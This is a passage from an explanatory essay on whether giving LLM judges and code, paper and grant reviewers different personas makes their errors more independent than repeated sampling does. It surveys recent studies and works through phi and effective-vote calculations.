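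Ji and colleagues studied how personas affect longer pieces of work. They collected real requests in which a user had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made two versions of each, with and without the role. They added the same rules to both versions, choosing rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, responded to both versions and continued each conversation with a simulated user. An LLM judge scored the responses' quality against checklists, and the researchers compared a sample of its scores with those of three people.

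In all eight models, the persona reduced the share of responses that followed the added rules, by 17 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 in GPT-5.4 and 30 in Llama-3.3-70B. Adjusting for response length made almost no difference, so longer responses don't explain the drop. Compliance fell more for rules about a response's content than for rules about its outer structure. If this carries over to judging, a reviewer with a persona might still give its verdict in the required form but neglect a rule about what to consider. Ji and colleagues tested writing tasks rather than verdicts, so this remains to be checked.

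The benefit was greater depth, meaning expert reasoning about priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. Depth rose by 8 to 20 percentage points in six of the models but hardly changed in Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one selected case, a user asked how to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a persona, the model described a generic prediction method. When the request included "as a data scientist", the model addressed the shortage of positive cases in the data and warned that the usual fluid treatment for sepsis can endanger patients with brain injuries. A persona that brings out such considerations could help a reviewer notice more, though this doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

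The evidence that personas increase fabrication is weaker. Ji and colleagues counted unsupported concrete details in responses, such as statistics, institutions or citations, but didn't check whether they were false. Scores for avoiding such details fell in six models, by 2.5 points at most, and rose slightly in two. The decline was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for response length. The most likely explanation is that personas make answers longer, and longer answers contain more unsupported details. This is still a reason for developers to read reviews cautiously, because a precise figure can make an objection look better founded than it is.

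### Small changes of prompt

A developer who compares personas to find the best reviewer may get a different winner after a minor change to the prompt. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas, including jobs, identities and two neutral baselines, on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested five Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, each in 48 settings that combined four ways of stating the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is).

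In every model, the best and worst personas under a setting that had proved stable were different from those under one that had proved unstable. How the prompt asked the question mattered more than how it stated the persona or what the temperature was. Prompts that asked for an explanation generally gave less stable results than prompts that asked only for an answer. A result such as "the sceptic is the most accurate reviewer" may therefore hold only for the exact prompt that produced it. These were small models answering questions rather than judging work, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current model used as a judge.

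Guerra-Solano and Li also measured whether a model with a given persona keeps getting the same questions right, which the accuracy figures of Laddha and colleagues can't show. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average difference in accuracy between two settings was only 1.6 percentage points. But of the questions the model answered correctly in at least one of the 48 settings, it answered only about 47% correctly in all 48. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was about 22%. Requiring success in every setting is demanding, and some of the variation at higher temperatures is chance. Even so, the model's errors varied considerably while its persona stayed the same. If two personas make different errors, the roles may not be the cause, so a researcher has to compare the difference with how much a single persona's errors vary between runs or wordings.

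### A constructed panel that differs only in severity

Differences in severity can make personas look more independent than they are, both to a reader and on the usual measure of independence. The example below is invented to show this. As in the payment example, three personas share one hidden quality score and differ only in the threshold above which they accept. Five of the ten items are good and five are bad, but some bad items score higher than some good ones. Errors are in bold.

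| Item | Hidden score | Strict (above 0.7) | Moderate (above 0.5) | Lenient (above 0.3) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Good | 0.8 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Good | 0.65 | **reject** | accept | accept | accept |
| Good | 0.6 | **reject** | accept | accept | accept |
| Good | 0.4 | **reject** | **reject** | accept | **reject** |
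| Bad | 0.6 | reject | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** |
| Bad | 0.4 | reject | reject | **accept** | reject |
| Bad | 0.35 | reject | reject | **accept** | reject |
| Bad | 0.2 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Bad | 0.1 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The strict judge makes three errors, the moderate judge two and the lenient judge three. The strict and moderate judges share one error, so their phi is

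(0.1 − 0.3 × 0.2) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.2182

The moderate and lenient judges also share one error and have the same phi. The strict and lenient judges share no errors, so their phi is (0 − 0.3 × 0.3)/0.21 = −0.4286. The mean of the three values is about 0.003, which the Kish formula converts into 2.98 effective votes, so by this measure the panel is almost perfectly independent.

But the majority verdict matches the moderate judge's verdict on every item, because that judge's threshold is again the middle one. The panel is therefore right on eight items out of ten, the same as the moderate judge alone.

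The mean phi is misleading here because the strict judge errs only on good items and the lenient judge only on bad ones. Their errors can never coincide, and this negative correlation cancels the positive correlation in the other two pairs. Calculating phi separately for good and bad items reveals some of the overlap. Phi is 0.41 for the strict and moderate judges on the good items, and the same for the moderate and lenient judges on the bad items. This is the highest value possible when one judge errs on one item out of five and the other on three, because the second judge also makes the first judge's only error, yet 0.41 looks like only moderate dependence.

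Together, the three votes give more information than one vote would. Three approvals mean a score above 0.7, two mean a score between 0.5 and 0.7, and so on. But the model could have given the score itself in a single run, so disagreement that comes from severity alone adds no information beyond that score.

A developer can look for this pattern in a real panel by checking whether the strict persona ever accepts an item that the lenient one rejects. If the two differ only in their thresholds, this happens only through random variation between runs, which the developer can estimate by running each persona twice on the same items. If it happens much more often than that variation would explain, the personas weigh the items differently, though this doesn't show that either is right more often.

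## Whether different personas on one model make different errors

ChatEval, the 2023 system in which judges with different role descriptions debated the quality of a text, is an early source of the claim that roles improve a panel. Its developers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported that diverse roles were essential, because the panel did worse when every judge had the same role description. But the judges could read each other's messages, so those with identical roles may have repeated one another in the debate even if they would have made different errors alone.

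Another early experiment, *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (2023), paired each persona with an approach to solving the problem, tried the pairs on fewer than 20 questions and kept the best few. Any improvement could therefore have come from the personas, the approaches or the selection.

For the developer with the payment service, the narrower question is whether the senior engineer and the sceptic are more likely than a second run of the security reviewer to catch the retry that charges a customer twice, if the security reviewer misses it the first time. All three personas run on one model and read the same code.

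### The repeated-sampling control

Repeated sampling means giving one model the same prompt several times. The answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. Three runs of one prompt therefore already produce some diversity, and only the diversity beyond that can be attributed to the roles in a persona panel.

A researcher could measure this by running each persona at least twice on every item in a set with known correct verdicts, using separate contexts and the same model, temperature and evidence. They would then calculate phi between two runs of the same persona and between runs of different personas, separately for good and bad items. If the roles lead the model to err on different items, phi will be lower between different personas. If phi is the same in both cases, using different personas varies the errors no more than rerunning one persona does.

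Suppose the variance in a judge's errors has three unrelated parts. Half comes from the model and is the same under every persona, 10% depends on the persona, and 40% is random variation between runs. Two runs of one persona share the first two parts, so their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Runs of two different personas share only the model's part, so their correlation is 0.5. By the Kish formula, five runs of one persona provide 1.47 effective votes and five different personas provide 1.67. A developer who compared the persona panel only with a single judge would attribute the whole gain of 0.67 votes to the personas, although repeating one persona would have provided 0.47 of it. Even an unlimited number of personas could not provide more than two effective votes, because the model's part of the error does not average out.

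The researcher also has to compare the two panels' accuracy, because a role that made the model guess at random would bring phi close to zero without making the panel any better. Personas that differ only in severity can also look almost independent, as the three judges with different thresholds did.

The closest experiments only partly meet this test. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) compared panels of mixed personas with same-sized panels without that mix, but they measured the accuracy of the final answers, not whether the judges erred on the same items. *CHOIR* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that different personas answer different questions correctly, but that difference is an effect of the role only if it exceeds the difference between two runs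 of one persona.

### Similar rationales

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) makes the most direct claim that roles fail to diversify a model. Patel gave Qwen2.5-14B three roles (a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert) and had each begin to reason about 100 school arithmetic problems. A second program, an encoder, converted each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Patel compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average similarity between roles was 0.888.

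Patel also calculated an effective rank, which is 1 if all three lists point in the same direction and 3 if they are at right angles and equally long. It was 2.17, from which Patel concludes that the three agents have the diversity of roughly two independent ones. But the effective rank is mostly the same similarity on another scale. If three lists are equally long and each pair has a similarity of 0.888, Patel's formula gives 2.22. If 0.888 were instead a correlation between errors, the Kish formula would give 1.08 effective votes. Neither number measures how many votes this panel is worth, because Patel measured the similarity of texts, not of errors.

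The similarity between two texts doesn't reliably show whether they contain the same errors. Two solutions to the same problem mention the same people, objects and quantities, so they will look similar even if one contains an arithmetic error. Two differently worded solutions can also reach the same wrong answer. Patel's agents wrote at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) at this stage, so some of the texts may have stopped before the step that decided the answer.

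The study also did not measure how similar three runs under the same role would be. If that figure were also 0.888, the roles would have added no variety, but if it were 0.96, they would have made the reasoning noticeably more varied. With a different encoder, on 50 of the problems, the similarity rose to 0.908 and the effective rank fell to 2.09. The rationales were very similar under both encoders, but the encoders' scales differ enough that no particular value can serve as a threshold for independence.

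Patel tried to improve the panel by making the lists less similar, but accuracy did not rise. One version of the voting method mathematically adjusted the lists until they were at right angles, which gave a similarity of 0 and the maximum rank of 3, and then used them to weight the votes. It answered 83% of the problems correctly in one run and 84% in another, compared with 87% and 85% for a version that used the original lists. The adjustment made the lists look independent but did not change the model's reasoning.

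One of Patel's extra trials comes closer to comparing roles with repeated sampling. Three roles without access to each other's reasoning answered 84 of the 100 problems correctly, while a majority vote over five ordinary samples answered 86 correctly. The two panels differed in size and in how they weighted votes, and accuracy varied by up to three points when Patel repeated the same procedure. The trial gives no sign that the roles helped, but it couldn't have detected a small benefit.

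### Accuracy with and without personas

Wang and colleagues built a system modelled on peer review. One copy of a model, the author, answers a question. Reviewers accept or reject the answer without seeing each other's reviews, and a meta-reviewer combines the reviews and decides whether the author must revise. In the main version, the reviewers have no personas, so they are repeated samples. In a second version, they have roles such as conservative or aggressive.

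The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, first without personas and then with them. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MMLU has questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K has school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Change on GPQA | Change on MMLU | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −1.7 | +3.7 | −3.0 |
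| Mixtral 8x22B | −4.0 | +2.3 | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.3 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

With personas, accuracy fell in all five models on both GPQA and GSM8K, by an average of 2.5 percentage points on GPQA and 1.7 on GSM8K. On MMLU it rose by an average of one point. Each model's change is the difference between two averages, each over three runs on samples of 100 questions, so most of the changes could be due to chance. But 11 of the 14 results that changed were decreases, so it is unlikely that personas have a sizeable benefit that these tests missed.

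Wang and colleagues give two explanations, based on reading the reviews. The first is that the model's randomness already made the reviews differ, and the persona prompts added little variation. The second is that the aggressive reviewers also criticised correct answers, which could confuse the meta-reviewer and lead the author to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The second explanation limits what we can conclude about independence from the result. Aggressive and conservative reviewers differ mainly in severity, so they were poorly suited to finding new kinds of error. Because the author revises its answer after the review, a panel could also lower the final accuracy even if its reviewers made quite different mistakes. A security reviewer and a performance reviewer might do better, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that pair.

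Borchers and colleagues gave models personas with different personalities on a task closer to judging. Two copies of a model decided which of eight codes, such as "encouragement" or "guiding feedback", applied to each of 579 segments of online mathematics tutoring. Each copy had a balanced, bold or empathetic persona. The copies first worked separately and then discussed any disagreements, and a third copy settled those that remained. Three of the six possible pairings gave both copies the same persona, so they serve as a repeated-sampling control. The researchers ran every pairing at three temperatures on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the largest of which was DeepSeek-R1 32B.

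In four of the six models, mixing personas reduced the odds that the two copies' first verdicts agreed, by between 20% and 46%. Raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random, also reduced those odds in all six models, and in some of them mixing personas then made little further difference. In Llama 3.2 3B, mixed personas cut the odds of immediate agreement by 46% at temperature 0, where two runs of the same prompt are nearly identical. At temperature 1, the odds were about the same for mixed and matched pairs, if the published coefficients refer to temperature on its original scale.

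This extra disagreement didn't lead to better labels. The mix of personas had no significant effect in any of the six models on how often the final labels matched those of human coders. The panels were also generally no better than one copy working alone. In 432 comparisons, the single copy did significantly better in 65 and the panel in five. All five involved the same model and the same code.

However, Borchers and colleagues used a crude measure of success, counting every decision about every code when most codes rarely applied. By the rates they report, a program that never assigned any code would have matched the human coders on about 92% of decisions, while the panels matched them on 81.6% to 90.0%. A persona mix that helped a panel find a few more rare codes but also caused a few more false alarms could have left this percentage unchanged. The final labels also followed a discussion,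 so we can't tell from them whether the two copies made different errors before they talked.

### A wider range of opinions

The best evidence that a role adds something repetition can't comes from questions with no single correct answer. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 such questions to seven chat models from seven providers. The questions came from real users and covered subjects such as social norms, religion and the ethics of AI. In one condition, the models answered without a persona. In another, each of 20 answers used a different persona, described in one sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher." Other conditions added demographic details or a life story.

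A language model then extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured how far apart they were in meaning. The one-sentence roles spread the opinions further apart in all seven models. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, had almost no effect. The roles increased the spread about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler alternatives, assigning personality traits. Adding age, race, gender and location to the occupation did not consistently increase the spread further, and reduced it in some models.

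More text doesn't explain the gain, because the models expressed fewer opinions under the most detailed personas (about 204 per question) than without any (338). When Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, the personas still produced between 13% and 61% more distinct categories, a significant increase in six of the seven models. The most detailed personas increased the number of categories by 46% when they answered separately, but by only 15% in group discussions, where they could read one another's answers.

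Because the control used repeated calls to the same model, these gains come from the roles and not from extra samples. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) similarly found that personas changed which concepts a model brought up, but the concepts still revealed which model had produced them, and the model's identity affected them more than the persona did.

A wider range of opinions doesn't show that judges make different errors. Yao's questions have no correct answers, so none of the opinions counts as an error, and Yao acknowledges that the measures could reward implausible or irrelevant ones. Human readers compared only the one-sentence roles with the fuller demographic profiles, so the evidence for a gain from adding a role at all comes from automatic measures. Reviewers who raise different concerns can also all miss the same fault, as in the payment example.

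The result is more relevant when the panel's task is to list concerns. If schoolteacher and nurse personas raise points that 20 ordinary samples would leave out, a developer can check each point on its merits, whether or not the personas' votes are independent.

### Different sets of correct answers

Dong and colleagues study reasoning questions that have correct answers. They change one demographic attribute of a persona at a time, such as gender, race, religion, disability or age. In an earlier version of the work, *CHOIR* (2025), overall accuracy stayed similar across personas, but even swapping a pronoun could change which questions the model answered correctly.

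A persona panel would be useful if its personas made different errors. Suppose two personas each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 10 of their 20 errors are on the same questions. At least one of them is then right on 90 questions, so a good way of choosing between their answers could in principle do better than either persona alone.

But Guerra-Solano and Li found the same pattern when they kept the persona the same and varied the prompt wording and temperature. A pronoun also gives the model no knowledge about a mathematics problem. If changing it alters which questions the model gets right, the most likely explanation is that some answers are so uncertain that almost any change to the prompt, perhaps even to its punctuation, can change them.

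Dong and colleagues use this variation to improve answers, with average gains of 15.1%, and report that the method works even when the original personas are poorly chosen. The method combines the personas while the model is still producing its answer, rather than taking a vote among finished answers, and adjusts how much weight to give to agreement and divergence between their lines of reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from this way of combining answers. To attribute the gain to the personas, researchers would have to compare it with the results of applying the same procedure to an equal number of paraphrased prompts without personas, and to repeated runs of one prompt.

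The gain is still a reason not to dismiss variation between prompts. Averaging over uncertain answers can make a system more accurate even if the variation has nothing to do with the characters in the prompts. But averaging can't do much about questions the model gets wrong under every persona, where a unanimous verdict is misleading.

### Roles that come with different evidence

*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest advantage of personas over repeated sampling in a judging task. Its system evaluates research ideas by searching for related papers, web pages and code, giving the results to five reviewers with different academic personas, and combining their reviews into a final decision. The main experiments ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and used ideas from papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, with the conferences' decisions as the correct answers. The system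 sorted 217 ideas into rejected, accepted and highlighted papers with 73.7% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for the best rival system.

Qiao and colleagues also varied the number of reviewers, with and without personas. Adding reviewers improved the results in both cases, so some of the benefit came from extra samples. But the gain levelled off without personas, while the panels with personas kept improving and did better on every task. Qiao and colleagues conclude that reviewers with different backgrounds reach a more genuine consensus than one reviewer who has to produce several opinions.

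However, each persona has both a background and a level of familiarity with research papers, web material and code. The system hides a random share of the search results to match, so a reviewer who knows little about code sees less of the code that the search found. The panel with personas therefore differs from plain repetition in both roles and evidence, and either could have produced its advantage.

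When Qiao and colleagues used a single reviewer to rank groups of ideas, the reviewer did worse with a persona than without one. They suggest that a single persona replaces the model's general bias with a more specific one. But a single persona also receives only part of the evidence, which could lower its accuracy by itself. Separating these explanations would take four panels of equal size: one with roles and hidden evidence, one with roles alone, one with hidden evidence alone, and one with neither.

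The evidence probably matters, because a persona can only draw out what the model's weights and context already contain. In the payment example, suppose the provider sometimes completes a charge after reporting that the request timed out, and only the provider's documentation mentions this. A payments-engineer persona might prompt the model to consider the possibility. But if the model has never learned how this provider behaves, every persona has to guess from the same general knowledge, and they will probably guess alike. A reviewer who has the documentation can look up what the provider does.

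Hiding different, randomly chosen evidence from each reviewer can also keep a misleading source from causing errors in all of them. Random forests, a standard machine learning method, use a similar technique. Each decision tree learns from a different random sample of the data and considers a random selection of variables at each branch, which makes the trees' errors less alike.

But hiding some of the evidence from each reviewer can make a panel miss faults, depending on how it combines its verdicts. Suppose that each of five reviewers sees a random 40% of the sources, and that one source misleads everyone who reads it. If the reviewers saw every source, all five would be wrong. With the partial selections, a majority reads the misleading source only 32% of the time. Suppose instead that this source is the only one that reveals a fault. A majority still reads it only 32% of the time, so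 a majority vote would usually miss a fault that any reviewer with full access would have found. But at least one reviewer reads it 92% of the time, so the panel would usually catch the fault if one well-supported objection were enough to stop approval.

More evidence doesn't always help either. When Qiao and colleagues used a simple method to give a single judge search results, its accuracy on the three-way decision rose only from 34.6% to 35.5%. Their full system first selects the passages that support or contradict each part of an idea. Removing that step made the results worse, as did restricting the search to research papers.

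Giving reviewers different documents also doesn't change how the model reads. If the model tends to misunderstand timeout rules, two reviewers with different descriptions of the same rule may both make the same mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by including evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the rule, such as the result of a test that simulates a timeout and counts the charges. If the test records two charges, the reviewer who receives that result can object with evidence that no persona could have supplied from the code alone.

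## Role panels that review papers, grant proposals and code

In a majority vote, a reviewer who alone notices a flaw is outvoted. But people often want a review panel to list problems rather than give a verdict, and then one good observation is enough. The developer with the payment service needs only one reviewer to report the double charge. Such a panel is useful if its members find different flaws.

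Suppose each of three reviewers finds 30% of the flaws in a piece of work. If they are independent, all three miss a given flaw with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so together they find 65.7% of the flaws. If they all find the same flaws, they find only 30% together. Taking a majority vote on each flaw would be a mistake, because at least two of three independent reviewers would notice only 21.6% of the flaws, fewer than one reviewer finds alone.

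False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the sound passages, three independent reviewers together object to 27.1% of them, while three identical reviewers object to 10%. A longer list of objections therefore does not by itself show that a panel is better.

Repeated sampling also lengthens the list. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of noticing each of half the flaws in a run and never notices the other half. On average, one run finds 30% of the flaws and three runs together find 46.8%. No number of runs can find more than 50%. Three personas would have to find more than 46.8% to improve on repeated sampling, and they could pass 50% only by making the model notice flaws it otherwise never notices. The Kish formula can't show whether this happens, since it applies to averages, not combined lists.

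### How similar AI reviews are

The largest body of evidence on whether AI reviewers write alike comes from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of its submissions. A detection program had labelled about 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. They compared the texts by cosine similarity, as Patel did with rationales. Pairs of AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for pairs of the other reviews. The gap is small (0.29 standard deviations), but it appeared in all 21 subject areas. Some of the other reviews had AI help, which may have narrowed the gap.

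These pairs of reviews concern different papers, so the result shows that AI reviews are somewhat more generic, but not whether AI reviewers of one paper make the same points. To examine that, Baumann and colleagues had AI agents, running on models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude, write new reviews of 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's human reviews, a gap of 1.47 standard deviations. The gap grew to 1.93 when the comparison covered only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so standard wording in the summaries doesn't explain it.

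Stock phrases may explain some of the similarity. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the Claude agent's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while even the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the reviewers missed the same flaws.

The AI reviewers' scores also correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Their agreement doesn't seem to reflect better judgement. The average human score ranked an accepted paper from the conference above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for the average AI score. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the committee had the human scores when it made its decisions, and most papers probably had more human reviews than AI reviews to average.

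Baumann and colleagues compared models with people but did not vary the reviewers' roles. Their results show the sameness that personas would have to reduce.

### Which errors different systems find

Planting errors in a paper lets a researcher check whether two reviewers find the same ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included misquoted citations, wrong numbers, faulty equations and contradictions between sections. Three LLM judges decided whether each review had identified each error. A human checked their decisions on one paper and agreed with 96% of them.

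For the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the correlation between the errors that six reviewing systems detected. This is the phi coefficient again, and it lay between 0.2 and 0.54 for every pair. The highest value was between the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service, and a group of three models that had received a one-sentence request for a referee report. (An error counted as found by the group if any of its three models found it.)

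Systems with similar instructions differed a good deal in how much they overlapped. The three models, given nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions and answering in a single call, had a correlation of 0.48 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had similar instructions but could also run programs and look up papers. Claude Code's correlation with Skepthical, the researchers' own system, was only 0.27, although Skepthical's instructions were the same in substance. Skepthical divides the work among specialist modules, requires them to retrieve cited papers and run checks, and uses models from three companies.

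Claude Code found 61.0% of the astrophysics errors and Skepthical found 70.6%. The correlation between which errors each found was 0.27, so together they would have found about 83%, compared with 89% if they had been independent. For citations and numerical errors, the correlation was only about 0.04. Architecture and models both changed in this comparison, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

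Changing only the prompt greatly changed how many errors a system found. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, less than half as many as with the detailed instructions. It had the same tools in both cases, but with the short request it only read the paper and replied, while with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs. A 471-word prompt that named four kinds of error to look for, with brief examples, raised detection to 53.1%. This supports checklists more than personas, since the prompt gave the reviewer tasks rather than a character.

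The short checklist also produced more false objections. When the three models worked in single calls without tools, 17% to 27% of their objections to clean astrophysics papers were false with the checklist, compared with 1% to 9% with the one-sentence request and 3% to 6% with the full instructions. On the machine-learning papers, the checklist and the full instructions both produced more false objections than the one-sentence request.

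The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The models ranked in the same order on the machine-learning papers.

Access to evidence helped when the model used it. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the astrophysics citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have retrieved the same papers but never did. Skepthical did not outperform the other systems on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better.

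Giving a reviewer a speciality doesn't guarantee that it will find the errors in that speciality. Skepthical's reviews identified 31 of the planted mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but its mathematics module found only 7 of them. Models reading the whole paper for general problems found most of the rest. The numerical module did better, with 27 of 36, and the citation module found 11 of 21. Those two modules missed errors mainly because they never selected the relevant statements for checking. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude make this attribution in a single pass, so the exact counts are uncertain.

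### A council of personas against simpler procedures

The audit included specialists but no contrasting personas. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested a panel closer to what developers build. They introduced 42 kinds of defect, such as an inflated budget, an unrealistic timeline or a missing staff member, into six real proposals to a British research funder. They compared three ways of reviewing each altered proposal with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model.

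The first reviewed the whole proposal in a single pass. The second reviewed related groups of sections separately. The third was a council of five personas: a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a technology evangelist, a methodological sceptic and an impact champion. Each member reviewed the whole proposal alone, then ranked the others' anonymised reviews. A chair combined everything into a final review.

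The table gives the average detection score. Each defect scores 1 if the review clearly identified it, 0.5 if the review partially identified it and 0 if the review missed it. Reliability is the share of the variation in a procedure's scores that reflected real differences between proposals rather than differences between runs. The last two rows cover all the reviews at a medium reasoning setting.

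| | Single pass | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, all defects | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Detection, funding defects | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Detection, impact defects | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Reliability of scores | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Tokens (millions) | 22 | 39 | 175 |
| Running time | 34 min | 2 h 40 min | 6 h 54 min |

The council used about eight times as many tokens as the single pass and detected no more defects overall. Its cost analyst may have helped slightly with funding defects, but its impact champion made no visible difference to impact defects. Reviewing section by section, without any personas, did better on both kinds of defect.

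This is fairly strong evidence against the council as a whole, but weaker evidence that its members all noticed the same things. The chair gave less weight to unusual comments, so one persona could have spotted a defect that never reached the final review. The researchers classified every claim in the reviews of two proposals, and 22% of the council's claims were negative, compared with 42% in the single-pass reviews. Either the chair left criticisms out or the more enthusiastic personas added praise. Thorne and colleagues scored only the final reviews, so the combined coverage of the five personas is unknown.

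The comparison also has problems that affect the other procedures. Thorne and colleagues stopped the council's runs at the highest reasoning setting after completing a quarter of them because the runs took too long, so the council's average probably comes mostly from lower settings. At the medium setting, reviewing by section generated about ten times as much output as the single pass, which gave it more chances to mention a defect. Reviewing by section also scored proposals about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale, and the detection score doesn't penalize unfounded criticism.

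A review panel can therefore lose coverage when it combines its findings. A chair who looks for consensus removes observations that only one reviewer made, along with false alarms. Debate can do the same, as when the critic in Qiu and Gill's code-review system gave up its objection to a real bug. Checking each objection against the work under review is a better way to filter them.

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) ran a panel of personas on one model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared their recommendations with the real decisions on 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The personas included a theorist, an empiricist, a "pedagogical" reviewer focused on clarity, and critical, permissive and neutral reviewers.

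| Reviewer or panel | Correct accept or reject decisions |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 70.6% |
| Theorist | 71.9% |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% |
| Critical | 53.6% |
| Permissive | 46.8% |
| Majority of theorist, pedagogical and empiricist | 71.2% |
| Majority of all personas | 75.1% |
| Meta-reviewer with all personas | 81.8% |

The three specialists were no more accurate as a group than the theorist alone, and barely more accurate than the neutral reviewer. The critical persona rejected nearly every paper and the permissive persona accepted nearly every paper, so these two mostly show how far a role can change severity. They also had almost no agreement with the other personas beyond chance. About 55% of the papers in the sample had been rejected, so rejecting every paper would have been slightly more accurate than using the critical persona.

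A majority vote of all the personas was 4.5 points more accurate than the neutral reviewer. Sahu and colleagues did not run the neutral reviewer several times and take a majority, so some of this gain could have come from repetition. The meta-reviewer, a role modelled on a conference's area chair, added another 6.7 points. But it also read a simulated reply from the paper's author and checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related work, so its advantage over voting may come from the checking.

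Sahu and colleagues showed that an ensemble of roles on one model can predict the conference's decisions better than one role. They did not count the flaws that each role found, so their results don't show whether the roles noticed different problems.

### More personas and more comments

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) comes closer to measuring coverage. It compares AI comments on 20 computer-architecture papers, all from the authors' own past submissions, with the human reviews those papers had received. For each paper, a tool chose reviewers from a pool of 200, which combined 10 research areas with 20 reviewing styles. Claude Opus 4.7 played the reviewers, who worked separately, and also judged whether their comments matched the human ones.

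The panel raised 72% of the human reviewers' concerns on average with four personas, 77% with seven and 85% with ten. Comments per paper grew from 38 to 94, and those that matched no human concern grew from 9 to 29. Some of those 29 may describe real flaws that the human reviewers missed, but an author would still have to check them.

Adding personas increased the share of concerns found by less than it would have if the reviewers were independent. If four interchangeable, independent reviewers find 72% of the concerns, ten should find about 96%, but the ten personas found 85%. Some of this shortfall arises because certain concerns are harder for any reviewer to notice. It doesn't show that personas are useless, since ten runs of one prompt would have had the same difficulty and might have found fewer concerns. Wu didn't test a panel without personas, so the study can't separate the effect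 of ten roles from that of ten runs.

The comments overlapped considerably. When Wu grouped those with similar meanings, the 94 comments per paper became 29 groups. In a typical paper, at least half of the groups had comments from only one persona. Groups with more than one persona averaged 3.8 personas.

Wu's results offer some support for treating agreement among personas as a signal. The tool ranked the groups by how many personas contributed and how serious they considered the problem. The ten highest-ranked groups contained 56% of the human concerns that the panel caught, compared with 28% for ten random groups. However, a group with many comments has more chances to match a human concern, and the ranking also used severity. Personas and human reviewers may also agree on the most obvious concerns, which are not necessarily the most important.

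With ten personas each, Opus 4.7 raised 85% of the human reviewers' concerns, Haiku 4.5 raised 83% and Sonnet 4.6 raised 77%. The eight-point gap between Opus and Sonnet equals the gain from increasing the panel from seven personas to ten. Wu used Opus to judge all three models' reviews, and it could have favoured its own.

*Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (Bansal, 2026) replaces job titles with four ways of questioning a code change. The Cynic asks what the code could do without, and the Skeptic asks which claims lack evidence. The Nyāya reviewer, named after an Indian school of logic, looks for gaps in the reasoning, and the Confucian checks whether names match what things do. In Bansal's illustration, a change renames some resources in a configuration file. A generic reviewer accepts it and suggests updating the documentation, while the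 Nyāya reviewer objects that live systems may still refer to the old names.

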